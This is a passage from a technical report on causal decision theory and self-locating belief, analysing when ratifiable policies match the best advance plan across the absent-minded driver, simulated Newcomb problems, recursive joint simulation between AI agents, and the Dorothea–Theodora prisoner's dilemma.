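Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the agreement between CDT and the best plan disappears under halfing. A halfer following the best plan has a credence of 2/3 in being at the first exit. Continuing then has an expected payoff of 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he wants to continue more often than he planned. Under CDT with halfing, the only plan he would not want to change is to continue with probability p ≈ 0.743, which has an expected payoff of 1.316 instead of the best plan's 1.333.

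The calculation also depends on what the driver thinks he controls. If he believes that any new probability he chooses now will also apply at the next exit, the only plan he will want to keep is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected value of only 1.19 in advance. He has counted the second exit twice, as an evidential theorist who uses thirding does.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox, because the driver determines his action only at the exit where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced that this was the only reasonable assumption. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to treat a change of action as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. An evidential theorist would ask the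 same question. A causal theorist can answer that the driver may well expect to act the same way at both exits, but that his action at one does not cause his action at the other.

### The simulation as the first exit

A predictor who simulates you creates the same kind of problem. The simulated choice is the first decision point and the real choice is the second. When you face the boxes, you don't know which point you have reached, and at the second you don't remember the first.

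The mathematics requires only that the choosers share a policy, have the same evidence and want the same outcome, so it applies to both stories despite two differences. The driver is one man at two times, while the simulation and the real chooser are separate beings. The driver's first decision can also end his journey, while the real chooser gets a turn whatever the simulated one does.

Let p now be the probability that you one-box, and suppose that the predictor always simulates you. The policy is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000 + 999,000p, so its advance value rises by $999,000 as p goes from 0 to 1. The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is $499,500, which is half that amount because there are two choosers. The same relation holds in the other two problems.

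| Problem | Expected number of decisions | Advantage under CDT with thirding | Rate at which advance value rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver (continuing) | 1 + p | (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) | 4 − 6p |
| Predictor always simulates (one-boxing) | 2 | $499,500 | $999,000 |
| Predictor simulates after Tails (one-boxing) | 1.5 | $332,667 | $499,000 |

In each row, the second column multiplied by the third gives the fourth. CDT with thirding therefore favours an act exactly when doing it slightly more often would improve the plan.

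### The theorem and its proof

A policy is ratifiable if CDT gives you no reason to deviate from it now, assuming you follow it at every other decision point. This means that each act the policy might have you do now has the highest expected value under CDT. A policy that mixes two acts is ratifiable only if you are indifferent between them, as the driver is at p = 2/3.

The theorem states that when every link between you and the rest of the problem runs through exact copies of you, every best advance plan is ratifiable under CDT with thirding.

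To see why, take any policy π and any act a. Let N(s) be the expected number of choosers in situation s when everyone follows π. Let Q(s, a) be the expected final payoff if one chooser in s does a and everyone else follows π, and let Q(s, π) be the expected final payoff if that chooser also follows π.

1. Change the policy slightly, so that each chooser does a with a small probability ε and otherwise follows π.
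2. The advance value changes by approximately ε × Σ N(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, π)]. The approximation ignores cases in which two or more choosers deviate, because their probability is of the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough.
3. Dividing by ε gives the derivative of the advance value in the direction of a, that is, the rate at which the plan improves as you shift towards a.
4. Thirding sets your credence in each situation at P(s) = N(s)/N, where N is the total expected number of choosers. The gain from doing a under CDT is therefore Σ P(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, π)], which is the derivative divided by N.
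5. If this gain were positive for some act, a slight shift towards that act would improve the plan. No shift can improve the best plan, so the best plan is ratifiable.

The second step shows why the copies can safely evaluate acts as CDT does. To evaluate an act under CDT, you imagine that one copy deviates while the others don't. This is a poor way to assess a large policy change, because all the copies would make it together. But when the change is very small, more than one copy is unlikely to deviate on any given occasion, so the assumption is almost exactly right. Thirding then gives the correct weights, because a policy change has more chances to make a difference in situations that arise more often.

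Piccione and Rubinstein proved the result for a single forgetful person by showing that if the person had a reason to deviate from a plan, they could have chosen a better one. As Cooper and colleagues explain, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed that proof into an exact test. A policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding if and only if its ex ante expected utility has no positive derivative for a shift towards any act.

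The theorem assumes that the expected number of decisions is finite and that you can randomise. The driver's case shows why the second condition matters. If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every exit, but he wants to abandon that plan as soon as he reaches an exit. He can't make a small shift, so the reasoning in the fifth step doesn't apply.

### Worse policies that are also ratifiable

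The converse of the theorem is false, since a policy can be ratifiable and still be much worse than the best plan. This happens when no small change to the policy would improve it but a large one would.

Suppose two exact copies of you sit in separate rooms, each with a green button and a red one. A charity you both care about will get $10,000 if you both press green, $6,000 if you both press red, and nothing if you press different colours. If each presses green with probability p, the charity's expected payout is 10,000p² + 6,000(1 − p)². The CDT advantage of green over red is 10,000p − 6,000(1 − p), or 16,000p − 6,000.

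| Policy | Advance value | CDT advantage of green |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Green with probability 3/8 | $3,750 | $0 |
| Always red | $6,000 | −$6,000 |

All three policies are ratifiable. If you expect your copy to press red, you will press red, although both of you would rather have pressed green. The policy in the middle row is the worst possible policy, but it is ratifiable because the derivative is zero at the bottom of a curve as well as at the top. You would be unlikely to stay there, since the slightest lean towards either colour gives you a reason to lean further, whereas always pressing red is stable.

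EDT avoids the trap here because your pressing green is conclusive evidence that your copy presses green. An evidential theorist therefore compares $10,000 with $6,000 and presses green. Thirding and halfing lead her to the same choice because every world contains two choosers.

Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the same problem arises for a single person, who makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. The best plan is to go right both times, but going left both times is also ratifiable, because he would gain nothing by changing only one of the choices.

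The driver can also get stuck with a worse policy. Grove and Halpern, whose comment Piccione and Rubinstein discuss in their reply, noticed that he values his best plan at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches an exit. Now suppose that at every exit someone offers him a payoff of 1.5 to stop driving. Always accepting would guarantee him 1.5, which is better than 4/3. But if he expects to refuse and follow his old plan, he values continuing at 1.6 at each exit, so he refuses. Accepting every time and refusing every time are both ratifiable, but refusing gives him 1/6 less on average.

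Aumann, Hart and Perry thought that an absent-minded driver could coordinate with himself only at the planning stage, before he sets out. That is a good answer if you have a planning stage. But if you had never heard of the boxes before you saw them, you would have to choose a policy while already unsure whether you were the simulation, and CDT might lead you to any ratifiable policy. You could decide to follow the ratifiable policy with the highest advance value, but then you would be choosing by advance value and using CDT only to confirm that you had no reason to deviate.

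This problem arises when several simulations jointly determine the prediction, but not when there is only one. With a single simulation, one-boxing has the same advantage under CDT whatever the other chooser does, so one-boxing with certainty is the only ratifiable policy at the usual prizes.

### Several unreliable simulations

Neal considers a predictor who can't simulate people perfectly and so runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. Repeating a deterministic simulation would only give the same result, but a predictor who hasn't measured your brain exactly might add some randomness to represent what he doesn't know. Neal analyses only the variation that arises when the real and simulated choosers all deliberately randomise, each one-boxing with probability p.

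At least two of the three simulated choosers one-box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The value of the policy is therefore

1,000,000 × [3p²(1 − p) + p³] + 1,000 × (1 − p)

Neal finds that the expected payoff is highest at p = 0.999833306, where it is $1,000,000.08. Certain one-boxing earns $1,000,000, so randomising gains eight cents on average.

The gain comes from the majority rule, which leaves the box empty only if at least two of the three simulated choosers two-box. At Neal's probability, you two-box about once in 6,000 times, and the extra $1,000 on those occasions is worth about 17 cents on average. The risk of an empty box costs you about 8 cents on average.

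Eight cents is enough to make certain one-boxing unratifiable. There are three simulated choosers and one real one, so your credence in being simulated is 3/4. If you are simulated, your choice matters only when the other two simulated choosers disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The CDT advantage of one-boxing is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000 = 1,500,000p(1 − p) − 250

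If everyone is certain to one-box, the simulated choosers never disagree and the advantage of one-boxing is −$250, so you would do better under CDT to two-box. At Neal's value of p the advantage is zero, and he notes that this policy is stable. If you moved slightly above or below that value, you would have a reason to move back.

Neal doesn't discuss the other ratifiable policies, but his formula implies that there are two.

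| Probability of one-boxing | Advance value | If you moved slightly away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999833 | $1,000,000.08 | You would return |
| 0.000167 | $999.92 | You would move further away |
| 0 | $1,000.00 | You would return |

Two-boxing with certainty is ratifiable because a single simulation that one-boxed would always be outvoted by the others. A chooser who uses CDT with thirding and expects to two-box can therefore leave with only $1,000, even though she accepts that she is probably a simulation. This can happen only if she is nearly certain that she will two-box, since even a one in 5,000 chance of one-boxing gives her a reason to one-box more often. But a philosopher who has defended two-boxing for decades might think her chance of one-boxing is lower than that.

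When the prizes are closer in size, randomising is worth more. If the opaque box may contain $2,500 and the other contains $1,000, the best plan is to one-box with probability 0.928. This plan earns about $2,535, while always one-boxing earns $2,500.

Neal thinks this result refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must make a single choice. It does refute the claim that they must always act alike, since the best plan relies on them occasionally acting differently. But someone who believes that one decision settles what all the copies do can reply that the decision sets the probability of each choice. The copies all adopt the same probability, and their randomising devices then produce different results.

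### Two players who watch their own simulation

So far every copy has wanted the same outcome. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to several forgetful players with different goals, and shows that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of the corresponding kind. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a case in which the players use simulation to gain each other's trust. The players are AI agents, which a device can simulate accurately because it has their source code.

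Suppose two players face the same choice as Carlsmith's twins, where each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Before they choose, a device simulates them making this choice and shows them the result. As in the original simulation argument, simulated players care only about what their real counterparts receive.

A single simulation doesn't help. Players who have just watched one know that they are real, so nothing they do can influence the other player, and both keep the $1,000. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated players use the device too, so that they also watch a simulation before they choose, and so on. To keep the chain finite, the device refuses each request with a small probability, say 1%. When it refuses, the players at that level must choose without seeing anything. The players one level up see those choices before making their own, the players above them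 see the choices from both levels, and so on up to the real players, who see the whole series.

Now nobody can tell whether they are real. However many simulations you have watched, there is a 99% chance that you are in one yourself and that someone above is watching you. Suppose that both players follow a version of the strategy known as grim trigger, sending the money unless they have seen either player keep it. If you keep the $1,000, you gain $1,000 if you are real. If you are simulated, the players above will see what you did and keep their money too, and your real counterpart will end up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The expected change is

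0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 999,000 = −$989,000

so you should send the money. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance of each further simulation is above 0.1%.

You cooperate because the other player may observe what you do and respond to it. This is an ordinary causal reason, so the players don't have to be similar or accept EDT. Carlsmith's selfish twins had no such reason, even when unsure which twin they were, because neither could see what the other did.

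Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game over and over, meaning that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both. The deepest simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round, and the real choice corresponds to the last. Let s be the chance that the device agrees to each request. The real choice comes after exactly k simulated ones with probability

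sᵏ × (1 − s)

This is also the weight of the round after k others in an infinitely repeated game where players discount each round by a factor of s relative to the previous one. Only the last round yields a payoff in the simulation game, while every round does in the repeated game, but the expected total payoffs are equal.

The equivalence also holds for a player who reasons from inside the game. Once you have seen how many simulations ran below you, your credence that there are exactly n levels between you and reality should be sⁿ × (1 − s), which is also the chance that a repeated game will go on for exactly n more rounds. Thirding and halfing both give this figure because only one level has exactly, say, 40 simulations below it, so each player makes at most one choice after seeing 40 simulations. The two rules can differ when a player may face several choices he can't tell apart, as the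 absent-minded driver does when he may come to two identical-looking exits in one journey.

Like repeated games, the simulation game has many equilibria. If s is high enough, any feasible outcome is an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than $1,000, the amount the other player could limit them to. Always keeping the money is also still an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect that players will have to agree to use the device, and that they will agree only if they all expect to do better than they would without it. That would rule out the equilibrium in which both keep the money, but still allow one player to receive almost $1,001,000 while the other gets barely more than $1,000.

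## Predictors that depend on you without copying you

The theorem linking CDT to the best advance plan covers only exact copies of you, so it doesn't apply to a predictor who reads your genes or a twin who merely tends to think as you do. Cooper and colleagues ask whether you could reason about such a predictor as if it ran simulations of you, so that CDT would still endorse the best advance plan. They show that you can whenever the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly with your policy. If a tiny change in your policy can make its behaviour jump, the approach sometimes fails, and they prove that no belief meeting two modest conditions can fix it.

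### Dependence functions

Let p be the probability with which you one-box. A dependence function F gives the probability that some other part of the world acts in a certain way when your policy is p. In Newcomb's problem, F(p) can be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box.

| How the predictor works | F(p) |
|---|---|
| Looks up how people like you choose, and ignores you | a constant |
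| Runs one simulation and copies its choice | p |
| Tosses a coin to decide between simulating you and guessing | 0.25 + 0.5p |
| Runs three simulations and follows the majority | 3p² − 2p³ |
| Fills the box only if you are certain to one-box | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 |

The function needn't describe a causal link, so it can represent either a predictor who reads genes or one who runs simulations. Cooper and colleagues use the term "dependant" for each part of the world that has a dependence function. The real chooser is a dependant too. Her function is usually just p, but it could differ if, say, a drug sometimes muddled her when she chose.

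### Dorothea and her twice-woken twin

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Dorothea decides once. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and the police wake her twice to ask for her decision. If she defects on either occasion, it counts against Dorothea as a defection. Dorothea cares only about her own payoff:

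| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating lowers Dorothea's payoff by 2, whatever her twin does. Regardless of Dorothea's own choice, two cooperative answers from Theodora raise Dorothea's payoff by 3. If Dorothea knows she is Dorothea and can't influence Theodora, CDT recommends defecting.

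The twins reason alike, though, so Dorothea's policy is evidence about Theodora's. In the first version of the story, if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Theodora is the more indecisive twin and never fully commits to either option.

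A predictor who ran three simulations of Dorothea would find a cooperating majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. If Theodora followed that majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise, she would cooperate with probability

(5/6)(3p² − 2p³) + (1/6)(1 − 3p² + 2p³) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

which is exactly F(p). Dorothea can therefore reason as if Theodora ran three simulations of her at each awakening, even if Theodora does nothing of the kind. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being simulated.

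As in the original simulation argument, a simulated Dorothea wants the real one to do well. Her advantage from cooperating under CDT has two parts:

- If she is real, cooperating costs her 2.
- If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates from 1/6 to 5/6. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates at her other awakening, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. The expected gain is 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3, or 4p(1 − p)F(p).

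Weighting these by her credences gives

(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2

A policy that mixes the two acts is ratifiable where this expression is zero, at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. Certain defection is also ratifiable, because the expression is negative at p = 0. We can compare the policies by Dorothea's expected payoff in advance, which is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

| Probability of cooperating | Advance value | Ratifiable? | If she moved slightly away |
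|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.083 | Yes | She would return |
| 0.36 | 1.677 | Yes | She would move further away |
| 0.88 | 2.193 | Yes | She would return |
| 1 | 2.083 | No | |

Dorothea's best advance plan, cooperating about 88% of the time, is ratifiable, but so is her worst policy. Certain cooperation isn't ratifiable, for the same reason that certain one-boxing wasn't with Neal's three simulations. If Dorothea starts out thinking she will probably defect, she has the same trouble as the copies who both press the red button. When her probability of cooperating is below 36%, CDT leads her towards certain defection, which leaves her 0.11 short of the best plan.

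### Which predictors simulations can imitate exactly

Suppose a predictor runs N simulations and responds only to what they do. Any sequence of simulated acts, such as cooperate, cooperate, defect, has a probability that is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. The predictor's behaviour must then be a sum of such products with non-negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse too, so an exact simulation model exists if and only if you can write F as a polynomial with non-negative coefficients in the probabilities of your acts.

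Dorothea's function has a negative coefficient in the form above, but you can remove it by multiplying the shorter terms by p + (1 − p), which equals 1:

F(p) = (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³

The test is easier when there are only two acts. A polynomial dependence function then works if and only if it is constant or stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does.

The function 4p(1 − p) fails the test. A predictor who fills the opaque box with this probability always leaves it empty for people who are certain what they will do, and always fills it for people who decide by tossing a fair coin. To imitate him using simulations, the box must be left empty whenever all the simulations two-box, because a committed two-boxer's simulations always two-box. But a coin-tosser's simulations will sometimes all two-box too, and the box will then be empty when it should be full.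 Running more simulations makes this error rarer but never rules it out.

### Adding simulations without limit

In the second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug while she is deciding. With probability 0.8 it leaves her reasoning alone, and otherwise it makes her choose at random, so she ends up cooperating with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate at both awakenings with that same overall probability. At each one, Theodora therefore cooperates with probability

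F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

The advance value is 2 − 2(0.8p + 0.1) + 3(0.8p + 0.1), or 2.1 + 0.8p, so the best advance plan is to cooperate with certainty. A square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce it.

You can get as close as you like, however, by having Theodora run N simulations and apply F to the fraction that cooperate. If three out of four cooperate, she acts as she would if p were 0.75. The same method handles the predictor who rewards coin-tossers. With 10 simulations he fills a coin-tosser's box 90% of the time, and with 100 simulations 99%. As N grows, the approximation becomes exact in the limit if F is continuous (has no jumps). Cooper and colleagues also show that the best plans for the approximate problems approach the best plans for the real one. In each approximate problem, the predictor relies only on copies of you, so the best plans are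 ratifiable under CDT with thirding.

With N simulations at each awakening, Dorothea's CDT advantage from cooperating is approximately 0.8/(2N + 1). She should cooperate once N is large enough, but that advice depends on increasingly strange beliefs. As N grows, her credence that she is one of Theodora's simulations, 2N/(2N + 1), approaches 1, while the influence of any one simulation approaches zero. In the limit, she would be certain that she was a simulation whose choice made no difference.

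The choice of approximations also matters. A contrived sequence of approximations can add ever finer ripples to F, and each ripple can create new ratifiable policies. By choosing the ripples carefully, you can make any policy the limit of ratifiable ones. But some ratifiable policies approach the best plans whichever sequence you use.

### Getting small changes right

Since CDT considers only a single departure from your policy, a simulation model only has to match F at the policy you expect to follow and give the right effect for a small change from it.

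Suppose Dorothea expects to cooperate with certainty. A model with one simulation per awakening is then enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. Thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself, where cooperating costs 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and 2/3 in being simulated, where it gains 3 × 0.949 × 0.422 = 1.2. The total is

(2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.6 ≈ 0.27

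so certain cooperation is ratifiable. The model would mislead her about a large change. It implies that if she always defected, Theodora would cooperate 52.7% of the time at each awakening, and the true figure is 31.6%.

A local model of this kind exists exactly when F is differentiable, meaning that F has a definite slope at every point. The model may differ from one policy to another, so Dorothea has to believe that her policy is evidence about which simulations Theodora runs but has no causal effect on that choice. This is an odd belief to hold about simulations, and Cooper and colleagues later drop simulations altogether.

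### Generalised Generalised Thirding

In this report, "thirding" is short for "Generalised Thirding". Generalised Generalised Thirding replaces the simulations with a weight ρ and a transformation function τ for each dependant.

Suppose you shift your policy slightly towards act a, so that you do a with a small probability ε and otherwise follow your old policy. A differentiable dependence function responds in proportion to the shift. The weight and the transformation function describe this response:

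new F ≈ old F + ε × ρ × (τ(a) − old F)

In words, τ(a) is the behaviour that the dependant moves towards when you move towards a, and ρ is how fast it moves compared with you. You then form your beliefs in two steps:

1. Your credence in situation s is P(s) = ρ(s)N(s) / Σ ρ(s′)N(s′), where N(s) is the expected number of times that s occurs and ρ(s) is the weight of the dependant who acts there.
2. If you are that dependant, your doing a makes it behave as τ(a) describes.

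For exact copies, you can set ρ to 1 and let τ(a) be doing a, which reduces the rule to ordinary thirding. If a predictor runs N simulations, setting ρ to N recovers the simulation model, but ρ needn't be a whole number.

In the square-root version, Cooper and colleagues give the drugged Dorothea a weight of 0.8, the chance that the drug leaves her reasoning intact, and give Theodora a weight of 2 at each awakening. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 + 2), or 1/6, and her credence in being Theodora is 5/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance of two cooperative answers by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The CDT advantage of cooperating is

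(5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6

at every policy, so certain cooperation is the only ratifiable one.

The weight of 0.8 makes sense as a count of undrugged Dorotheas, but it fits the formal definition only at p = 1/2. At other policies, τ would have to assign a probability below 0 or above 1. A weight of 1 works for every policy if τ makes the drugged Dorothea cooperate with probability 0.9 when she chooses to cooperate and 0.1 when she chooses to defect. The credences then become 1/5 and 4/5 and the advantage becomes 0.16, but her advice stays the same.

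Their main theorem is that if every dependence function is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with Generalised Generalised Thirding if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's advance value to first order. Every best advance plan meets this condition and is therefore ratifiable.

The proof is the same as for exact copies, except that ρ(s)N(s) replaces N(s) and following τ(a) replaces doing a.

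As before, a ratifiable policy can be a bad one. In the first version of Dorothea's story, the rule permits the best plan, but it also permits defecting with certainty and the disastrous 36% policy.

### A predictor who poisons the wine

The theorem doesn't cover a predictor who reacts abruptly. In one of Cooper and colleagues' counterexamples, you have a bottle of wine. Yesterday a predictor worked out whether there was any chance at all that you would drink it, and poisoned it if there was. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100.

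The best advance plan is never to drink, because the wine is poisoned whenever you drink, and any other plan gives you some chance of drinking.

Suppose you expect to follow that plan. If you are whatever part of the predictor's mind decides about the poison, your choice doesn't matter, because the real chooser isn't going to drink. If you are the real chooser, the wine is safe, because the predictor foresaw that you wouldn't drink it, and drinking it would gain you 1. CDT therefore recommends drinking as long as you give any credence to being the real chooser, which means the best plan isn't ratifiable.

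The proof uses two conditions to exclude beliefs unusual enough to avoid this conclusion. A theory of self-locating belief is "faithful" if it always gives you some credence in being an exact copy of yourself that has a chance of existing, and if you think that doing something makes that copy more likely to do it. A theory is "fanciful" if it ever gives you credence in a situation that your own policy makes impossible. No faithful, non-fanciful theory can support abstinence here. Generalised Generalised Thirding is faithful and not fanciful, but it doesn't apply here because the predictor's dependence function jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p rises above 0.

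A fanciful drinker could abstain if her credence that she was in front of poisoned wine was just over 1/101. But if the poison caused only a mild headache worth −0.01, her credence would have to be above 99%. Cooper and colleagues don't allow beliefs to depend on the payoffs, so to abstain however weak the poison was, she would have to be certain that the wine was poisoned, even though anyone who knew her policy could be certain that it wasn't.

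A more gradual predictor causes no such trouble. Suppose he runs 1,000 simulations and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. The best plan is to drink with probability about 1 in 200,000, and CDT with thirding endorses it. With more simulations, the best probability shrinks but never reaches zero.

A jump doesn't always stop CDT from endorsing the best plan, either. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if you are certain to one-box. If you expect to one-box, you can give some credence to being his forecast, which matters a great deal to a real chooser who is about to open that box. CDT can then endorse certain one-boxing. The wine case is different because nobody drinks the wine under the best plan, so the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

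Relaxing the conditions further doesn't help much. Cooper and colleagues describe problems in which F follows p in equal steps, which can be as small as you like. On any one step, a range of policies is optimal for a range of payoffs. A theory can endorse all of them whatever the payoffs only if it makes you indifferent between your acts throughout, and it can do that only by having you believe that your choice has no effect. Every policy that mixes the acts is then ratifiable, including the bad ones.

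### Copies that share a coin

The theorems also assume that each dependant randomises independently. Cooper and colleagues show that the theorems can fail without this assumption. They use a variant of a case from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which argues that CDT can lead you to lose money voluntarily in a single choice.

You may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. The predictor has simulated you and put $3 in whichever box the simulated chooser didn't take. If the simulated chooser took neither, the predictor put the $3 in a random box.

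If the two choosers can toss separate coins, the best plan is to pick a box by coin toss. Half the time you and the simulated chooser pick different boxes, and you win $3, so your average profit is 50 cents. This plan is also the only ratifiable policy under CDT with thirding.

Suppose the two choosers can't randomise separately, so they always do the same thing. Any box you take will then be empty, so the best plan is to decline. But if you expect to decline, you also think the simulated chooser declined, which gives each box a 50% chance of containing $3. If you are real, paying $1 for a box looks like an expected profit of 50 cents. If you are simulated, your choice makes no difference, because the real chooser will decline. CDT therefore recommends taking a box, and everyone who follows the advice loses $1. Starting with a different expectation doesn't help, because at least one box always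 seems to have at least a 50% chance of containing the money.

Another variant of the offer shows why the simulation models use sampled acts, even though a predictor who had your source code could read off your probabilities directly. In this variant, the predictor fills a box only if he would see the same act in four simulations out of four. The best plan is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time and to favour one of the two boxes by roughly 79 to 21. This plan is ratifiable with sampled acts, but not if your whole policy goes straight into F when you are the simulation. Suppose your policy does go into F, and you favour box 1. If you are real, box 2 is more likely to hold the money, so you want to take box 2. If you are the simulation, you also want to choose box 2 for certain, so that the predictor will fill the box that the real chooser favours. You would therefore abandon the plan in either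 role.

### Beliefs designed to fit a plan

Cooper and colleagues require a theory to set your credences independently of the payoffs. They want beliefs that justify good policies, and without this requirement one could rescue CDT by picking whatever credences recommend the best plan. They also describe the beliefs as correct in the respects that matter to CDT. Given the policy you expect to follow, the beliefs give the right effect for a small departure from it, and given those beliefs, the policy is optimal. If the theory is also faithful and not fanciful, they consider the beliefs reasonable enough to justify the policy, at least where dependence is smooth.

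Those standards permit many different beliefs about being simulated. In the first version, if Theodora ran a fourth simulation at each awakening and ignored it, Dorothea's credence in being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but the ratifiable policies would stay the same. Weights permit an even wider range of beliefs. The table gives four permitted sets of beliefs for the square-root version, when Dorothea expects to cooperate with certainty.

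| Dorothea's weight | Theodora's weight at each awakening | Credence in being Dorothea | CDT advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.267 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 0.160 |
| 98 | 1 | 98% | 0.008 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 1% | 0.008 |

A larger weight makes her more confident that she is a particular dependant, but it also makes her think her choice has less influence there. The two effects cancel, and in every row the advantage multiplied by the total weight is 0.8, the rate at which the advance value rises with p. So the problem fixes how much each dependant counts in her decision, but not how likely she is to be Dorothea. It allows any credence between 1% and 98%, whereas each side of the Sleeping Beauty dispute defended a specific credence, either 1/2 or 1/3.

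It is also unclear why Dorothea should give any credence to being Theodora, since she may know that Theodora isn't simulating anyone and simply has a similar mind. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should identify with whatever behaves like you, conscious or not. They also point out that if you rule out being something that depends on your policy, CDT can recommend something other than the best advance plan, as it does for twins who can tell themselves apart by the colour of their shoes. That gives you a reason to wish you believed you might be such a thing, but it may not persuade a causal theorist who sets her credences by her evidence. If Dorothea is sure that she is Dorothea, CDT tells her to defect, and in the square-root version she can expect 2.1 instead of 2.9.

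## Problems in which you have already seen the outcome

In Newcomb's problem, you choose without knowing whether the million is there, and EDT recommends one-boxing because your choice is evidence about whether it is. If you can already see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about that, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. The best plan to make in advance may still be to leave the $1,000 behind. But if the predictor runs simulations, the million you see may be simulated, and both theories can then recommend following that plan.

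### Two transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if he predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise, he leaves it empty. You see that the large box is full. You can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the large one, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. The predictor foresees this, so people who follow either theory nearly always find the large box empty and get only $1,000.

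An evidential theorist could give herself a reason to one-box by making a commitment before she looks. In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, she puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if she one-boxes. When she sees the million, taking the extra $1,000 would cost her $1,001. The escrow is worth $999,000 to her, but only if she foresees that she would two-box without it, because one-boxing pays the same either way. She also has to hear about the problem before she sees the boxes.

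A simulation can have the same effect without any preparation. Suppose the predictor predicts your choice by simulating you in front of a full box, and let p be the probability that you one-box when you see the million. The simulated chooser always sees a full box. The real chooser sees one only if the simulated chooser one-boxed, which has probability p. So when you see the million, thirding gives you a credence of 1/(1 + p) that you are the simulation and p/(1 + p) that you are real.

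If you are real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If you are the simulation, one-boxing fills the real box. The real chooser then gets $1,000,000, or $1,001,000 if she two-boxes, instead of the $1,000 she would take from beside an empty box. That is an average gain of 1,000,000 − 1,000p. The CDT advantage of one-boxing is therefore

[(1,000,000 − 1,000p) − 1,000p] / (1 + p) = (1,000,000 − 2,000p)/(1 + p)

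| Probability p that you one-box | Credence in being the simulation | CDT advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | $666,000 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $499,000 |

The advantage is positive at every p, so one-boxing with certainty is the only ratifiable policy. A committed two-boxer who sees the million should conclude that she is the simulation, because the predictor would never have shown the real her a full box. The calculation also fits the theorem about exact copies. The advance value of a policy of one-boxing with probability p is 1,000 + 1,000,000p − 1,000p², and its slope is the CDT advantage multiplied by 1 + p, the expected number of choosers who see a full box.

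The other combinations lead to the same choice. Under halfing, your credence that you are the simulation is 1 − p/2, which is never below one half. Under EDT, if the two choosers always act alike, the real chooser gets $1,000,000 if you one-box and $1,000 if you two-box.

If the large box holds only $1,500 when full, the slope is 1,500 − 2,000p, and the best plan changes to one-boxing with probability 0.75. This plan earns $1,562.50 on average, because sometimes the simulated chooser one-boxes and the real one then takes both boxes.

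### Which sight the predictor simulates

The predictor could instead test how you respond to an empty box. The essay on transparent boxes distinguishes four policies, since you can one-box or two-box when you see a full box, and do either when you see an empty one. The table shows what the real chooser earns when the predictor runs one simulation and fills the real box if the simulated chooser one-boxes.

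| Policy | He simulates you seeing a full box | He simulates you seeing an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

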